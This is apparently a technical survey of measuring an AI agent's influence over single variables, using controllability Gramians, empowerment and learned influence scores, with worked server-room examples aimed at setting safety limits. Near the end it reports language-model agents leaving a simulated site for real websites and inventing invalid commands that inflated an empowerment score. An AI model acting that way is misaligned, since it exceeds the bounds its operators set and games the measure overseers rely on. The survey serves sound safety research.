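When the other room is free to change, the effort values are 1/W22 and 1/W11. When the other room is held at zero, they are the diagonal entries of the inverse of the two-by-two block of W for the two rooms. Sato (2026) proves in *Relationship Between Controllability Scoring and Optimal Experimental Design* that holding other variables fixed can never lower the effort. A safety limit should therefore use 12.5 for the office, not 15.9, because an agent that moves the office might let the server room change too.

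The last two rows of the table cover the agent's intended task, warming the server room. When the agent does this using the least energy, the office ends up 0.11 degrees warmer. Ending with the office at its usual temperature takes 27 per cent more energy, so avoiding this side effect is practical here, although the office still cools by 0.02 degrees along the way.

These formulas compare the agent with a baseline. *Energy Scaling of Targeted Optimal Control of Complex Networks* (Klickstein, Shirin and Sorrentino, 2016) uses an energy formula based on the distance between where the chosen variables would have ended without any input and where the controller wants them. Changes that would have happened anyway therefore require no energy.

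Roy and Xue come closest to treating the Gramian as a safety measure. They study networks in which each member drifts towards a weighted average of its neighbours, and they interpret the energy needed to move a quantity by one unit as its security against manipulation. They also find that the weighted average of the variables that takes the least energy to move is always a single variable, the one with the largest diagonal entry in the Gramian. So if moving any single variable by one unit takes at least a given amount of energy, moving any weighted average of them by one unit does too. Their paper is about networks in general, and nobody seems to have published a way to use 1/Wii to set limits for an AI agent.

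### The choice of horizon

Each extra step adds another squared weight, so the diagonal entries can only grow with the time allowed.

| Steps | W11 (server room) | W22 (office) | Most the office can move with one unit of energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 1.3125 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| No limit | 1.33 | 0.119 | 0.34 |

A designer who looked only one step ahead would conclude that the office was safe. Because the figure grows with each step, the figure for the last step also covers every earlier step, so an agent can't exceed it by warming the office halfway through and letting it cool again.

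In stable systems, where disturbances die out, the sum approaches a limit that engineers can find by solving a set of linear equations. Summers and colleagues use the limit because it is easier to compute. It also suits a safety measure because it holds however long the agent runs.

### What the usual summaries leave out

Control engineers often reduce the Gramian to one number, and Summers and colleagues describe the common choices. The trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, measures how easily the inputs move the system on average. The determinant is related to the volume of the region the agent can reach with one unit of energy. The smallest eigenvalue describes the hardest direction to move in, where a direction is a fixed mixture of the variables.

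For the two rooms, the trace is 1.3925, the determinant is 0.0825 and the smallest eigenvalue is 0.062. In a mirror-image building, the agent's cooling unit is in the office and heat leaks into the server room. The two diagonal entries swap, and the agent can move the office by 1.15 degrees instead of 0.28. But all three summaries stay the same, because none of them depends on the order of the variables.

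Another fault of the determinant and the smallest eigenvalue as measures of influence is that both fall to zero once the state includes the outdoors, however much the agent can change the rooms. These measures are meant for engineers who want to control every variable, so a single variable that can't be moved counts as a failure.

The largest eigenvalue is safer, because no diagonal entry can exceed it. Capping it would protect every variable but, like capping any single total, would set the same limit for the office and the server room.

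Summers and colleagues used the summaries to choose 7 of 25 possible locations for actuators, the devices that apply inputs, in randomly generated systems. On average over 10,000 systems, placements that maximized the trace made the few largest eigenvalues even larger and the small ones smaller. Control can therefore be very uneven whether the trace is high or low.

Their analysis also includes a result that is more useful for setting limits. The Gramian of several actuators is the sum of their separate Gramians, so each diagonal entry is also a sum. Suppose the agent also gets a radiator in the office that adds one degree there per unit of input. The radiator adds 1.3125 to W22, raising it from 0.08 to 1.3925. It therefore accounts for 94 per cent of the new total, and removing it would return W22 to exactly 0.08.

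The effort needed to move a single variable matters more in large systems, where controlling every variable is far harder than controlling one. In a three-node example from Klickstein and colleagues, moving all three nodes to set values took 382 units of energy, while moving just one to its set value took 66.3. In their larger simulated networks, the worst-case energy fell exponentially as they reduced the share of nodes to control. A system can therefore look nearly impossible to control as a whole even when a particular side dimension takes little energy to move.

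Distance from the inputs partly explains why some dimensions take more effort to move than others. *Control Distance and Energy Scaling of Complex Networks* (2018) finds that the few targets farthest from any input account for most of the total control energy. This is somewhat reassuring about remote variables, but a designer who treated the total as typical would badly underestimate the agent's influence over nearby ones.

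### Units and coordinates

The diagonal entries depend on the units. If someone measures the office temperature in tenths of a degree, every value of x2 becomes ten times larger and W22 rises a hundredfold, from 0.08 to 8. The office temperature now appears much easier to move than the server room temperature, although the building hasn't changed.

Dividing each variable by the designer's tolerance for it solves this, as it did for the maximum in the previous section. Suppose the designer tolerates changes of five degrees in the server room and half a degree in the office. One unit of energy then moves the server room by 23 per cent of its tolerance and the office by 57 per cent, whatever units the temperatures are recorded in. The ranking has reversed again, this time because the designer tolerates less change in the office.

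Process engineers met the same problem when deciding which valve should control which temperature. They use interaction measures, which are tables with a row for each output and a column for each input. Each entry shows how strongly that input moves that output. *Resolving issues of scaling for gramian based input-output pairing methods* (Bengtsson, Wik and Svensson, 2019) examines three such measures that use Gramians. Using a simulated network of heat exchangers with four temperatures and four valves, it shows that these measures can mislead even after the standard rescaling, which makes each variable's likely range run from 0 to 1.

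All three measures gave the same pairing, which performed worse than two alternatives. With the best controller settings, its penalty, based on squared deviations from the target temperatures, was 3,235, compared with 1,788 for the pairing from an older measure called the relative gain array and 990 for the pairing from a newer index. The poor result came from one valve that had little effect on anything, so all the entries in its column were tiny. In one of the tables, none was above 0.0091, while another valve had an entry of 0.55. The method maximized the sum of the chosen entries, and the choice of what the weak valve controlled barely changed that sum.

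Bengtsson and colleagues recommend repeatedly dividing the rows and columns by their sums until each row and column adds up to one. The result no longer depends on the original units, and it led to considerably better pairings across many generated systems. But this rescaling would ruin a measure of influence because it removes the overall size of each row, which is what matters to a designer who wants to limit the agent. The server-room table has only one column, so dividing each row by its sum gives 1 for both the server room and the office. Bengtsson and colleagues can ignore the size of a row because they only want to find the best input for each output. Their tables before rescaling are still a good model for recording which permissions give an agent influence over which variables.

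We can also change the variables that describe a system, not just their units. For example, we can describe the two rooms by the sum and difference of their temperatures, each divided by √2 to keep lengths unchanged. The diagonal entries for these new variables are 0.85 and 0.55. The gap is much smaller than the one between 1.31 and 0.08, and neither new entry corresponds to a single room.

This is less of a problem if someone has already decided which quantities matter. The figure of 12.5 for warming the office depends only on how office temperature is defined, so it stays the same however we describe the rest of the building. The figure of 15.9 also depends on what the agent has to hold fixed. If the agent must return the sum of the two temperatures to zero, instead of the server room's temperature, the effort of warming the office rises to 20.5. This is another reason to prefer 1/Wii.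 But a ranking of the dimensions is meaningless until someone has chosen them, and a model that learns its own variables from data could just as well learn the sum and difference of the two temperatures.

### Balanced coordinates

Engineers have a partial answer to this dependence, developed for simplifying large models. They use a second matrix, the observability Gramian, which measures how strongly each state later affects a chosen set of outputs. *A Balanced Truncation Primer* explains that neither matrix is enough by itself, because a state that barely affects the outputs may still matter if the inputs can push it very far.

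If a system is stable, its inputs reach every state, and every state shows in its outputs, one can rescale and mix its variables so that the controllability Gramian P and the observability Gramian Q become equal and diagonal. The new variables are the balanced coordinates, and the shared diagonal entries are the Hankel singular values. *Balanced Truncation via Tangential Interpolation* (2024) shows how to compute these values without changing coordinates, as the square roots of the eigenvalues of PQ. The values are the same whichever coordinates describe the state.

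What they do depend on is the outputs. For the server-room system with no time limit, three choices give these values:

| Outputs | Larger value | Smaller value |
|---|---|---|
| Server room only | 1.33 | 0 |
| Office only | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| Both rooms | 1.43 | 0.34 |

The outdoors adds a third value of zero in each case. If the designer lists only the server room as an output, the measure leaves out the office, because the office's temperature never affects the server room. The values also still depend on the output's units. Recording the only output in tenths of a degree instead of degrees makes its Hankel singular values ten times larger.

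Human judgment might reasonably guide the choice of outputs for a measure of side effects. If the outputs are the quantities that people care about, a balanced coordinate scores highly only when the agent can move it and moving it would noticeably affect those quantities. This would solve the problem that earlier impact measures had with displaced air molecules. But balanced coordinates are mixtures of the original variables, so a limit on one would be hard to explain to the people in the office, and they could not tell from that limit alone how warm the office could get.

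### Controllability scores

Kazuhiro Sato and a colleague recently introduced controllability scores for the individual nodes of a network. Each node is assumed to have its own input, and a fixed budget of input strength is divided among the nodes. A node's score is its share of the budget under the best division. In one version of the score, the best division maximizes the determinant of the Gramian, and in another it minimizes the average energy needed to reach a new state.

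Sato's 2026 paper shows that a change of units affects the two versions differently. In a system of two variables that do not interact, the average-energy score gives each variable half of the budget. Recording one variable in units ten times larger changes the split to 10 to 1. The determinant version keeps the even split, because a change of units multiplies the determinant by the same factor for every division of the budget. However, Sato cautions that the theorem protects only the scores of the original inputs. If the new coordinates mix the old variables, the theorem does not give scores for the mixtures.

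The scores rank the places where a push is most effective, but a designer of limits wants to know which variables a given agent can move. Sato (2025), in *Controllability Allocation Scores for Targeted Network Intervention*, narrows this gap by separating the places to push from the variables to move. The designer could choose a side dimension as the target and find which inputs should get the largest share of the budget. Those would be the first permissions to withdraw.

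With a single target, the Gramian is one number to which each input contributes separately, so the best division gives the whole budget to the input that contributes most. In the building with the radiator, that input is the radiator. The problem is harder with several targets, and Sato shows that considering only the targets instead of the whole network can completely change the best division. For example, when every two nodes influence each other equally, the determinant score for the whole network is the same at every node, but the scores can differ when only some nodes are targets.

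These numbers come from a model that may be wrong. Yamada and Sato (2026), in *Robustness of controllability scores for stable linear network systems*, prove that small errors in A cause at most proportionally small errors in the scores. If the gap between two nodes' scores is large enough compared with the total error, their ranking will not change. The constant in this guarantee has to cover the worst possible error, so the bound can be much larger than the actual error in the scores.

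They also derived a quick way to predict how the scores respond when a link weakens, and tested it on nine networks of 100 nodes. When a link lost at most one per cent of its strength, the median error of the prediction was below 0.6 per cent. When the link disappeared, the median errors ranged from 22 to 73 per cent, and the worst was 650 per cent.

The diagonal entries of the server-room Gramian behave in a similar way. Leaving a link out of the model is more dangerous than getting its strength wrong. If the wall passes twice as much heat as the designer believed, the agent can change the office temperature by 0.57 degrees instead of 0.28, and a generous margin could cover that error. But if the designer left the wall out of the model, W22 is zero, so a margin set as a percentage of W22 is also zero.

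### Systems that are not linear

Few of the systems an AI agent works with are linear. The exact extension of the Gramian to nonlinear systems uses energy functions instead, but according to *Gramians for a New Class of Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025), computing them is intractable for systems with more than a few variables. Researchers therefore estimate Gramians from simulations.

*emgr* (Himpe, 2022) describes a software package that does this for any simulator that accepts inputs and returns outputs, even if A and B are unknown. The package runs the simulator repeatedly, pushing one input at a time by various amounts. In each run it subtracts a baseline from the outputs, multiplies the deviations together, and divides by the square of the push. The empirical Gramian is the average of these results over all sizes of push. The linear example shows why this works. One unit of input at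 the start moves the office by 0, 0.2 and 0.2 degrees over the next three steps, and the squares of these numbers add up to 0.08, which is W22.

Himpe concludes from a decade of work on the package that the approach usually gives an acceptable approximate answer, however complex the system. In a test on a model of cell signalling, a related Gramian identified all five parameters that no experiment on the model's outputs could determine, and four of the six that cannot be determined in practice, with no false positives. This is good evidence for the method as a tool of analysis, though the test covered parameters, not the influence of inputs.

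In a linear system, √(Wii × E) is a true maximum, but in a nonlinear one it only summarizes the pushes that were tested, so an acceptable average is not enough to set a limit. Suppose the server room has a fire alarm that goes off at five degrees above normal. Pushes of one unit would never trigger it, so the estimate would show no influence over the alarm, even though a push of ten units would set it off. Empirical Gramians used to set limits therefore have to include pushes as large as the agent could make. Himpe's package can also rescale each variable by the largest value it reached in a simulation, but this should not replace a tolerance, because it magnifies variables that hardly moved.

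Newer methods account for how influence varies across the state space. *Controllability-Based Input Allocation in Quantum System* (2026) computes a Gramian for the outputs that covers small departures from a nominal trajectory. This trajectory serves as the baseline, and the results hold only near it. *Scalable iterative Gramian synthesis for control-affine systems* (2026) computes a Gramian along the path that the controller actually steers, and tests the method on a 100-dimensional model of a brain network. In *Nonlinear balanced truncation model reduction through scalable Taylor series* (2026), each Hankel singular value is a function of the state. An AI agent's influence over a dimension can therefore grow as it works. An agent that has just obtained an administrator's password is in a different part of the state space, and a Gramian computed earlier no longer applies.

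### What could energy mean for software?

The cooling agent's energy is the sum of its squared settings. An agent that edits databases and sends messages has no such settings. There appears to be no published definition of energy for it, but the control literature would allow one. Klickstein and colleagues describe energy as a measure of effort, and their more general formula gives each input its own weight. Sato notes that in social or brain networks the inputs may be policies, allocations of resources or local treatments. A software agent's effort might be measured in commands, money, computing time or human approvals.

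The designer can easily give different actions different effort weights in the mathematics. Multiplying an input's weight by four cuts its contribution to the Gramian to a quarter and halves the distance it can move any variable on a fixed effort budget. But the weights restrain the agent only if the budget corresponds to a real limit, such as a motor's maximum power or a cap the operator enforces on spending or daily write operations. If the designer assigns a hundred units of effort to deleting a file and nothing enforces the budget, the calculated influence falls while the real influence stays the same.

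Another problem with squaring the inputs is that it favors small steps. Ten pushes of 0.1 have a combined energy of only 0.1, whereas a single push of 1 has an energy of 1. In the server room, heat leaks away between pushes, which limits what an agent can gain by going slowly. But for a variable that keeps every change, such as a database record, the diagonal entry of the Gramian equals the number of steps, so it grows without limit. With one unit of energy, an agent can move such a variable by 10 units over 100 steps and by 100 units over 10,000 steps. Measuring effort in proportion to the size of each change would remove the advantage of small steps. Limiting the size of each action would require a different calculation.

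Even the size of an action is hard to define in software, where one command can delete a single record or a million. If the agent's input is the number of commands, the entry of B for a bulk deletion is a million, and that one command accounts for nearly all of the agent's influence over the table. Counting changed records instead would assign different amounts of effort to the two deletions. But it would still assign the same effort to deleting a duplicate as to deleting the only copy of a patient's file, unless the designer gave those records separate dimensions.

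## How many different outcomes can the agent choose between in each dimension?

The Gramian requires a measure of effort, and software has no built-in one. Information theory can measure influence without it, by counting the different outcomes the agent can reliably choose between. By this count, an agent has more influence over a form field it can set to any of a thousand values than over a box it can only tick or clear.

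### Counting outcomes in bits

Information theorists measure uncertainty in bits. The toss of a fair coin has one bit of uncertainty, and a choice among eight equally likely outcomes has three. If an outcome Y takes each value y with probability p(y), its uncertainty, or entropy, is

```
H(Y) = − sum over y of p(y) log2 p(y)
```

The mutual information between an action A and an outcome Y is the average amount by which knowing the action reduces the uncertainty about the outcome:

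```
I(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)
```

Suppose an agent chooses whether to turn a light on or off with equal probability. If the switch always works, the mutual information between the agent's choice and the light's state is one bit. If the switch does the opposite of what the agent chose one time in ten, it falls to 0.53 bits, and if a timer controls the light instead, it is zero.

Mutual information also depends on the agent's habits. An agent that always leaves the light off shares no information with it, even though the switch works. Channel capacity removes this dependence by taking the largest mutual information over all the ways of choosing actions:

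```
capacity = max over p(a) of I(A; Y)
```

The capacity of a telephone line is the most data it can carry. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) treats an organism's actions as the message sent through a channel and its later sensor readings as the received signal. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, stress that this maximum is taken over all the ways the agent could choose its actions, regardless of the strategy it follows, so empowerment measures what the agent could do. When chance plays no part, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. A robot that can reach 32 squares of a maze in five moves then has five bits of empowerment.

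The original definition of empowerment counts only outcomes that the agent can sense. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) gives the example of a robot that can push a box but has no sensor for the box's location, so pushing the box adds nothing to its empowerment. This makes sense in a theory of animal behaviour, but it would be a dangerous rule for measuring side effects, since an agent often has no sensors for things unrelated to its task. A safety measure should use the designer's instruments, or the true state, instead of the agent's sensors.

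### The capacity to a single variable

Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, add a matrix C to the definition, which selects the parts of the state that count. They use it to study groups of agents that each try to increase their own empowerment. If C selects a single variable, the result is a measure for one dimension:

```
E_i(s) = max over p(a) of I( a ; x_i(n) | s )
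```

Here a is a whole sequence of n actions, s is the current state and x_i(n) is the value of variable i after the last action. Krakovna's 2017 proposal can then be stated precisely as keeping E_i small for every side dimension and leaving it unrestricted for the rest. The definition of E_i is a special case of a published one, but no published work appears to use it to limit an agent.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* gives an example of why it helps to measure each dimension separately. A robot can give a person control over either a board of seven switches that nobody cares about or four outcomes that the person might want. Over three steps, the board provides 9 bits of empowerment, while control over the four outcomes provides only 3.70 bits. A robot that maximized the person's total empowerment would therefore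 hand over the useless board. A cap on an AI agent's total empowerment would also work poorly, because harmless switches could use up most of the allowance.

Measured separately, each switch on the board gives three bits, because the person can flip it or leave it alone at each of the three steps. The seven values add up to 21 bits, but the whole board gives only 9, because the person can flip only one switch per step. Adding the values for single dimensions therefore doesn't give the total, since each is calculated as if the agent devoted all its actions to that dimension.

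### The server room in bits

For temperatures, we must also assume some noise, because a continuous variable without noise has infinite capacity. Salge and colleagues explain that a real number has unlimited decimal places, so an agent with perfectly precise controls could store any amount of information in it. Without noise, the agent in the server-room system with the leaky exhaust would have infinite empowerment over the outdoor temperature, a result as uninformative as that of Kalman's test.

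Suppose instead that each final temperature reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees, so its variance σ² is 0.01. The errors are normally distributed and independent of each other. Suppose also that the energy of the agent's inputs averages at most P = 1.

The reading for variable i is a weighted sum of the inputs plus the error. To send the most information through it, the agent should make its inputs proportional to the weights, as it did to move the office as far as possible. This produces a signal with variance P × Wii, where Wii is the variable's diagonal entry in the Gramian. The standard formula for a channel with bell-curve noise then gives

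```
E_i = ½ log2( 1 + P × Wii / σ² )
```

Shah and colleagues give a more general formula, which reduces to this one when C has a single row. Three steps of the example produce these values:

| | Wii | Signal variance / noise variance | Bits | Distinguishable levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server room | 1.3125 | 131.25 | 3.52 | 11.5 |
| Office | 0.08 | 8 | 1.58 | 3 |
| Outdoors | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

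The last column is 2 raised to the number of bits. In the office, the agent can choose between roughly three outcomes, such as cooler, normal and warmer. This interpretation is rough because a capacity describes what is possible over many uses of the channel. The leaky exhaust affects the outdoors so weakly that the agent's empowerment there is about two ten-billionths of a bit.

For a linear system with a known noise level, the bits give the same information as the diagonal of the Gramian, but on a logarithmic scale. A designer can convert a limit of b bits back into degrees, since it allows a signal variance of σ²(4^b − 1). A limit of half a bit on the office allows a variance of 0.01, so the agent could typically move the office by about 0.1 degrees, no more than the thermometer's error. To meet that limit by restricting energy alone, the designer would have to cut P from 1 to 0.125, which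 leaves the agent 2.06 bits over the server room.

If the agent uses both rooms to carry information at once, it has to divide its energy between them. Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, calculate this joint capacity with a standard method called water-filling. It replaces the variables with independent mixtures of them, each with its own gain. Energy goes to the mixture with the highest gain until the next one becomes equally worthwhile, as water poured into a vessel with an uneven floor fills the deepest part first. Tiomkin and colleagues call the gains singular values of the matrix that links actions to states, but the formula needs the squares of those values, which are the eigenvalues of the Gramian.

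For the two rooms, the eigenvalues are 1.33 and 0.062. The best division puts 58 per cent of the energy into the first mixture and 42 per cent into the second, which gives a joint capacity of 4.07 bits. The separate values add up to 5.11 bits. The joint capacity can't exceed that sum when the errors in the readings are independent, but it can exceed it when the same random disturbance affects both readings. In an extreme case, each of two dimensions has a capacity of zero bits on its own, while the pair has a capacity of one bit.

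### Units, noise and mixtures

Recording the office temperature in tenths of a degree raises its Gramian entry from 0.08 to 8 and the variance of the thermometer's error from 0.01 to 1, so their ratio is still 8 and the agent still has 1.58 bits. Any other relabelling that keeps different values different, such as replacing a price with its logarithm, also leaves the number of bits unchanged.

This protection disappears if σ doesn't describe a real error. Suppose an analyst has a noiseless simulation and always adds an error of 0.1, in whatever unit the simulator uses. Measuring the office temperature in tenths of a degree would then raise its score from 1.58 to 4.82 bits. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) lists a resolution convention, the horizon and the cost of energy among the things that must be fixed before a system has a definite empowerment.

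Rounding can also change how many outcomes an agent appears to have. Salge and colleagues imagine an agent that moves 0.2 units at a time along a line, while the analyst rounds its position to the nearest whole number. At 1.5 the agent appears to have a choice, because one step can take it to either 1 or 2, but at 1.0 it appears to have none, because a step in either direction still rounds to 1. This difference is an artefact of the analyst's rounding, but it would be real for a value that a database stores as a whole number.

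One sensible convention is to set σ to the smallest change that matters to the designer. With the tolerances from the previous section, five degrees in the server room and half a degree in the office, one unit of energy gives the agent 0.04 bits over the server room and 0.20 bits over the office. This reverses the ranking, as rescaling the Gramian by the tolerances did. The values now reflect how many outcomes the agent can choose between that differ enough to matter to the designer, rather than enough for a thermometer to detect.

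Mixing the variables still changes the capacity for each dimension, as it did for the Gramian. The agent's capacity is 3.21 bits for the sum of the two room temperatures and 2.90 bits for their difference, even though the joint capacity remains 4.07 bits.

### Precision is different from size

Amodei and colleagues explained why a simple penalty on empowerment would fail. Empowerment measures how precisely an agent can control its environment, which can differ greatly from how much it can change. In their example, a button that cuts off the electricity to a million houses gives the agent at most one bit of empowerment, because the agent can only press it or not. But if somebody in the room writes down everything the agent does, the agent has maximum empowerment, even if the notes affect nothing else.

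Measuring each dimension separately solves the problem of the notes, because the notebook becomes one dimension with a high value, and the designer can exempt it without relaxing the limit on any other dimension.

Separate limits for each dimension only partly solve the problem of the button. If the electricity in each house is a separate dimension, the agent has one bit of influence over each of a million dimensions and would violate a million limits. If the designer records the whole district's supply as a single yes-or-no variable, the agent has one bit of influence over it, the same as over a reading lamp. The designer can set a lower limit for the district than for the lamp, but must already know that the district matters more, because the measure doesn't capture importance.

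Empowerment can also be low when an action carries a small risk of disaster. Suppose a command has one chance in a thousand of cutting off the district's power, which otherwise never fails. The agent's empowerment over the power supply is then about 0.0005 bits, so even a seemingly strict limit of 0.01 bits would permit the command.

An agent that can choose among 64 coloured labels for a patient's file has six bits of influence over the label, but only one bit over whether the file exists if it can either delete the only copy or leave it alone. A designer who applied the same limit to every field would restrict the choice of labels first, even though deleting the file could do more harm.

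In the linear example, the size of the agent's effect changes its empowerment only through a logarithm. If the wall passed ten times as much heat, the agent could move the office by 2.8 degrees instead of 0.28 with one unit of energy, but its empowerment over the office would only about triple, from 1.58 to 4.82 bits. The formula also limits only the average energy the agent uses. An agent that does nothing on 99 occasions and spends 100 units of energy on the next has used one unit on average, and it can warm the office by 2.8 degrees on that occasion even with the original wall. Empowerment therefore can't replace a limit on the largest possible change.

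Amodei and colleagues pointed out that an agent penalized for empowerment might destroy a vase to remove the option of breaking it later. Measuring influence over the vase separately doesn't prevent this, because a broken vase gives the agent fewer choices, so breaking it still lowers the penalty. An upper limit on empowerment is better than a penalty because an agent already under the limit gains nothing by going lower. But an agent that starts above the limit could comply by smashing the vase. To prevent this, the designer would have to lower its empowerment by removing controls before it starts, or count the vase's destruction as an effect as well.

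### When should the designer measure the outcome?

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2019) objects that empowerment depends on an arbitrary number of steps. In one of its examples, empowerment depends on whether that number is even or odd, no matter how large it is. The same would be true of a door that the agent can open or leave shut at every odd step, if a spring always shuts it at the next step. The agent would have one bit of influence over the door after 99 steps and none after 100.

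In the server-room system, the agent's empowerment over the office is 0 bits after one step, 1.16 after two and 1.58 after three, and it approaches 1.84 as the number of steps grows. It keeps rising because the example has noise only in the final reading. If random disturbances entered the building at every step, a longer wait could make the result noisier and lower the value.

A designer who measures each dimension separately must still choose a horizon. The designer could take the largest value at any step up to the end of the deployment, which would give one bit for the door, but this treats each moment by itself. Turner and colleagues give another example, in which two situations have the same empowerment at every horizon, although only one lets the agent choose an early and a later outcome independently. They suggest measuring the capacity from actions to the whole path of states instead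 of the final state, though they prefer a measure of power based on rewards.

When applied to one variable, that repair counts all the histories the agent could give the variable. If a thermometer measures the office temperature after each of the three steps, with an independent error each time, the capacity to all three readings is 1.81 bits, compared with 1.58 bits for the last reading alone. The difference comes from histories such as warming the office and then letting it cool.

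Another choice is whether the agent can react to what it observes along the way. Most calculations assume that it fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance. Salge and colleagues expected that allowing reactions would make little difference in most settings, but it could make a large difference for an agent that can find passwords. Suppose a door has a random four-digit code that the agent can read at the first step and enter at the second. No sequence chosen beforehand opens the door more than one time in ten thousand, but an agent that can act on the code it reads has almost a full bit of influence over the door. *Goal Revelation* uses a definition that covers both whole paths and reactions and never gives a lower value than the usual definition.

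### Scoring influence over one object

Researchers in robotics already estimate influence object by object, though to help agents gain it. Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, start from the fact that a robot arm can move an object only when it is close enough to touch it. Their score for object j in state s is the mutual information between the arm's next action and the object's next state:

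```
C_j(s) = I( A ; next state of object j | s ),   with A chosen at random
```

They estimate it by training a neural network to predict a bell curve over the object's next state from the current state and an action. They then draw 64 random actions and measure how much each prediction differs from the average of all 64. If every action leads to the same prediction, the arm has no influence over the object at that moment.

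Seitzer and colleagues tested whether a threshold on this score could detect when influence was possible. In one simulated task, the agent slid an object by bumping into it, and in another, a robot arm picked up an object. The score's average precision, where 1 is a perfect ranking, was 0.98 on the sliding task and 0.96 on the robot arm task. A score based on the simulator's contact signals reached 0.78 and 0.77, and an earlier method based on a neural network's weights reached 0.13 and 0.44.

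The researchers also used the score as a reward for a robot arm. When rewarded only for influence over the object, the arm learned within 2,000 attempts to grasp it, lift it and hold it in the air. When they added a suitable amount of this reward to the task reward, the arm reached a 60 per cent success rate four times as fast. Penalizing influence over a side object would presumably teach the arm to avoid it, but the paper doesn't test this.

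The measure needs no baseline for the object's natural motion. In one of the test worlds, a table turns by itself and carries the object along. That motion doesn't count as the arm's influence, because it is the same whatever the arm does.

The score is weak as a safety limit because it assumes random actions and covers only one time step. In the server-room system, the score for the office would always be zero, because the agent's input takes two steps to get there. Seitzer and colleagues mention influence that passes from one object to another as future work. Random actions also make the score a lower bound on one-step empowerment, and the gap can be huge. Suppose one command in a million deletes a database. If the agent picks commands at random, the mutual information between its command and the database's survival is only about 0.00002 bits, but an agent that knows which command deletes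 the database has one bit of influence over whether it survives.

The method also assumes that the world is already divided into objects and that the full state is visible. Its accuracy depends on the learned model, and Seitzer and colleagues found that deep networks sometimes had difficulty learning the link between actions and objects. If the network misses this link for a side object, the agent appears to have no influence over that object.

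### Training skills that each change one thing

Hu, Stone and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangled Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, train an agent to influence each part of the world state separately. Their method, DUSDi, is for agents that practise before they have a task. In their example, an agent learning to drive should be able to switch on the headlights without changing the speed or steering.

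DUSDi gives the agent a set of dials, one for each factor of the state, and trains it to act differently depending on how the dials are set. If Z_i is the setting of dial i and S_i is the factor it should control, the agent maximizes

```
sum over i of [ I(S_i ; Z_i) − λ × I(all other factors ; Z_i) ]
```

The first term raises the agent's reward when a dial affects its own factor, and the second lowers it when the dial affects the others. Nobody can calculate these quantities directly, so Hu and colleagues train neural networks to predict each dial's setting. One network receives only the dial's own factor as input, and another receives all the remaining factors. The agent's reward is higher when the first network predicts well and the second predicts badly.

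On a scale from 0 to 1 for how well its skill components stayed separate, DUSDi scored 0.86 in a simple shooting game, 0.71 in a world where one controller moves ten agents, and 0.83 in a simulated home with a mobile robot. An agent with the same components but without the separated objective scored below 0.02 in all three. The separate skills also made later tasks in these worlds easier to learn.

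This is probably the closest existing training method to what Krakovna had in mind, because it rewards influence over one factor and penalizes influence over the rest. After practice, Hu and colleagues freeze the skills and train a second controller that can act only by setting the dials. A designer could give that controller the dials for the permitted factors and lock the others, although Hu and colleagues don't discuss this.

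But the locked dials would offer only partial protection. λ was 0.1 in all the experiments, so one extra bit of influence over a dial's own factor could offset up to ten bits of leakage into the others. Hu and colleagues deliberately keep λ below 1 because an agent sometimes has to affect one object to control another, such as when it uses a tool. That is reasonable for learning skills, but it gives the wrong priority when a side dimension must stay unchanged.

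The penalty may also underestimate the leakage, because a network's success at guessing a dial's setting gives only a lower bound on the information about that setting in the other factors. If the network fails to detect some trace of the dial in a side factor, the agent isn't penalized for it. A safe penalty needs an upper bound. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and explain that upper bounds are complicated to compute.

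### Measuring language-model agents

Agents that edit records and send messages for people usually work through text, which can describe the same state in many ways. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026) introduce EELMA, a method for estimating empowerment from logs of such agents at work. They intend it to evaluate general capability without requiring a written goal for every test.

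EELMA converts each observation and action into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. It then learns to pick out what the agent observes some steps later from a set that also includes observations from other runs. The number of steps is random, with smaller numbers more likely. One version of the method uses only the current observation to do this, and the other also uses the agent's action. The difference between their scores estimates how much information the action adds about the future.

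Song and colleagues call the result effective empowerment. Unlike classical empowerment, it uses the actions the agent really chooses instead of maximizing over all possible actions, so an agent would get no credit for having a password it never thinks of using. Effective empowerment lies between effect and influence.

The researchers first tested the method on text versions of a small grid of squares and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods. They could calculate the true values for both, and the estimates followed these closely, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94. When another language model reworded the observations, the typical error on the grid was 0.048 bits, compared with 0.302 for a method that counted each wording as a separate state. Removing the instruction to reason before acting reduced the agents' empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on the grid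 and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the puzzle.

They then applied EELMA to WebArena, a set of simulated websites, using GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B. Newer models have since replaced all four. Empowerment rose with task performance on three of the four kinds of site, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. The shopping site showed no clear relationship, possibly because its tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on reaching the right page.

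Another experiment required the agent to find login details on a hidden page before it could use a shop's administration panel. GPT-4o with a short memory succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details scored an average of 0.268 bits, while invalid attempts averaged −0.094. The negative value is an approximation error, since true mutual information can't be below zero. Nobody had specified in the method that logging in mattered, so the method might help operators notice when an agent gains access.

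EELMA also gave high scores to behaviour that didn't help with the task. In 40 per cent of its runs on the simulated forum site, the Qwen model left the site and visited real websites, which produced varied observations and raised its score. In a retail customer-service test, smaller models scored higher than larger ones because they invented invalid commands, each of which returned a different error message. In the airline version of that test, where the models completed more tasks, empowerment rose with model size, from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74 bits.

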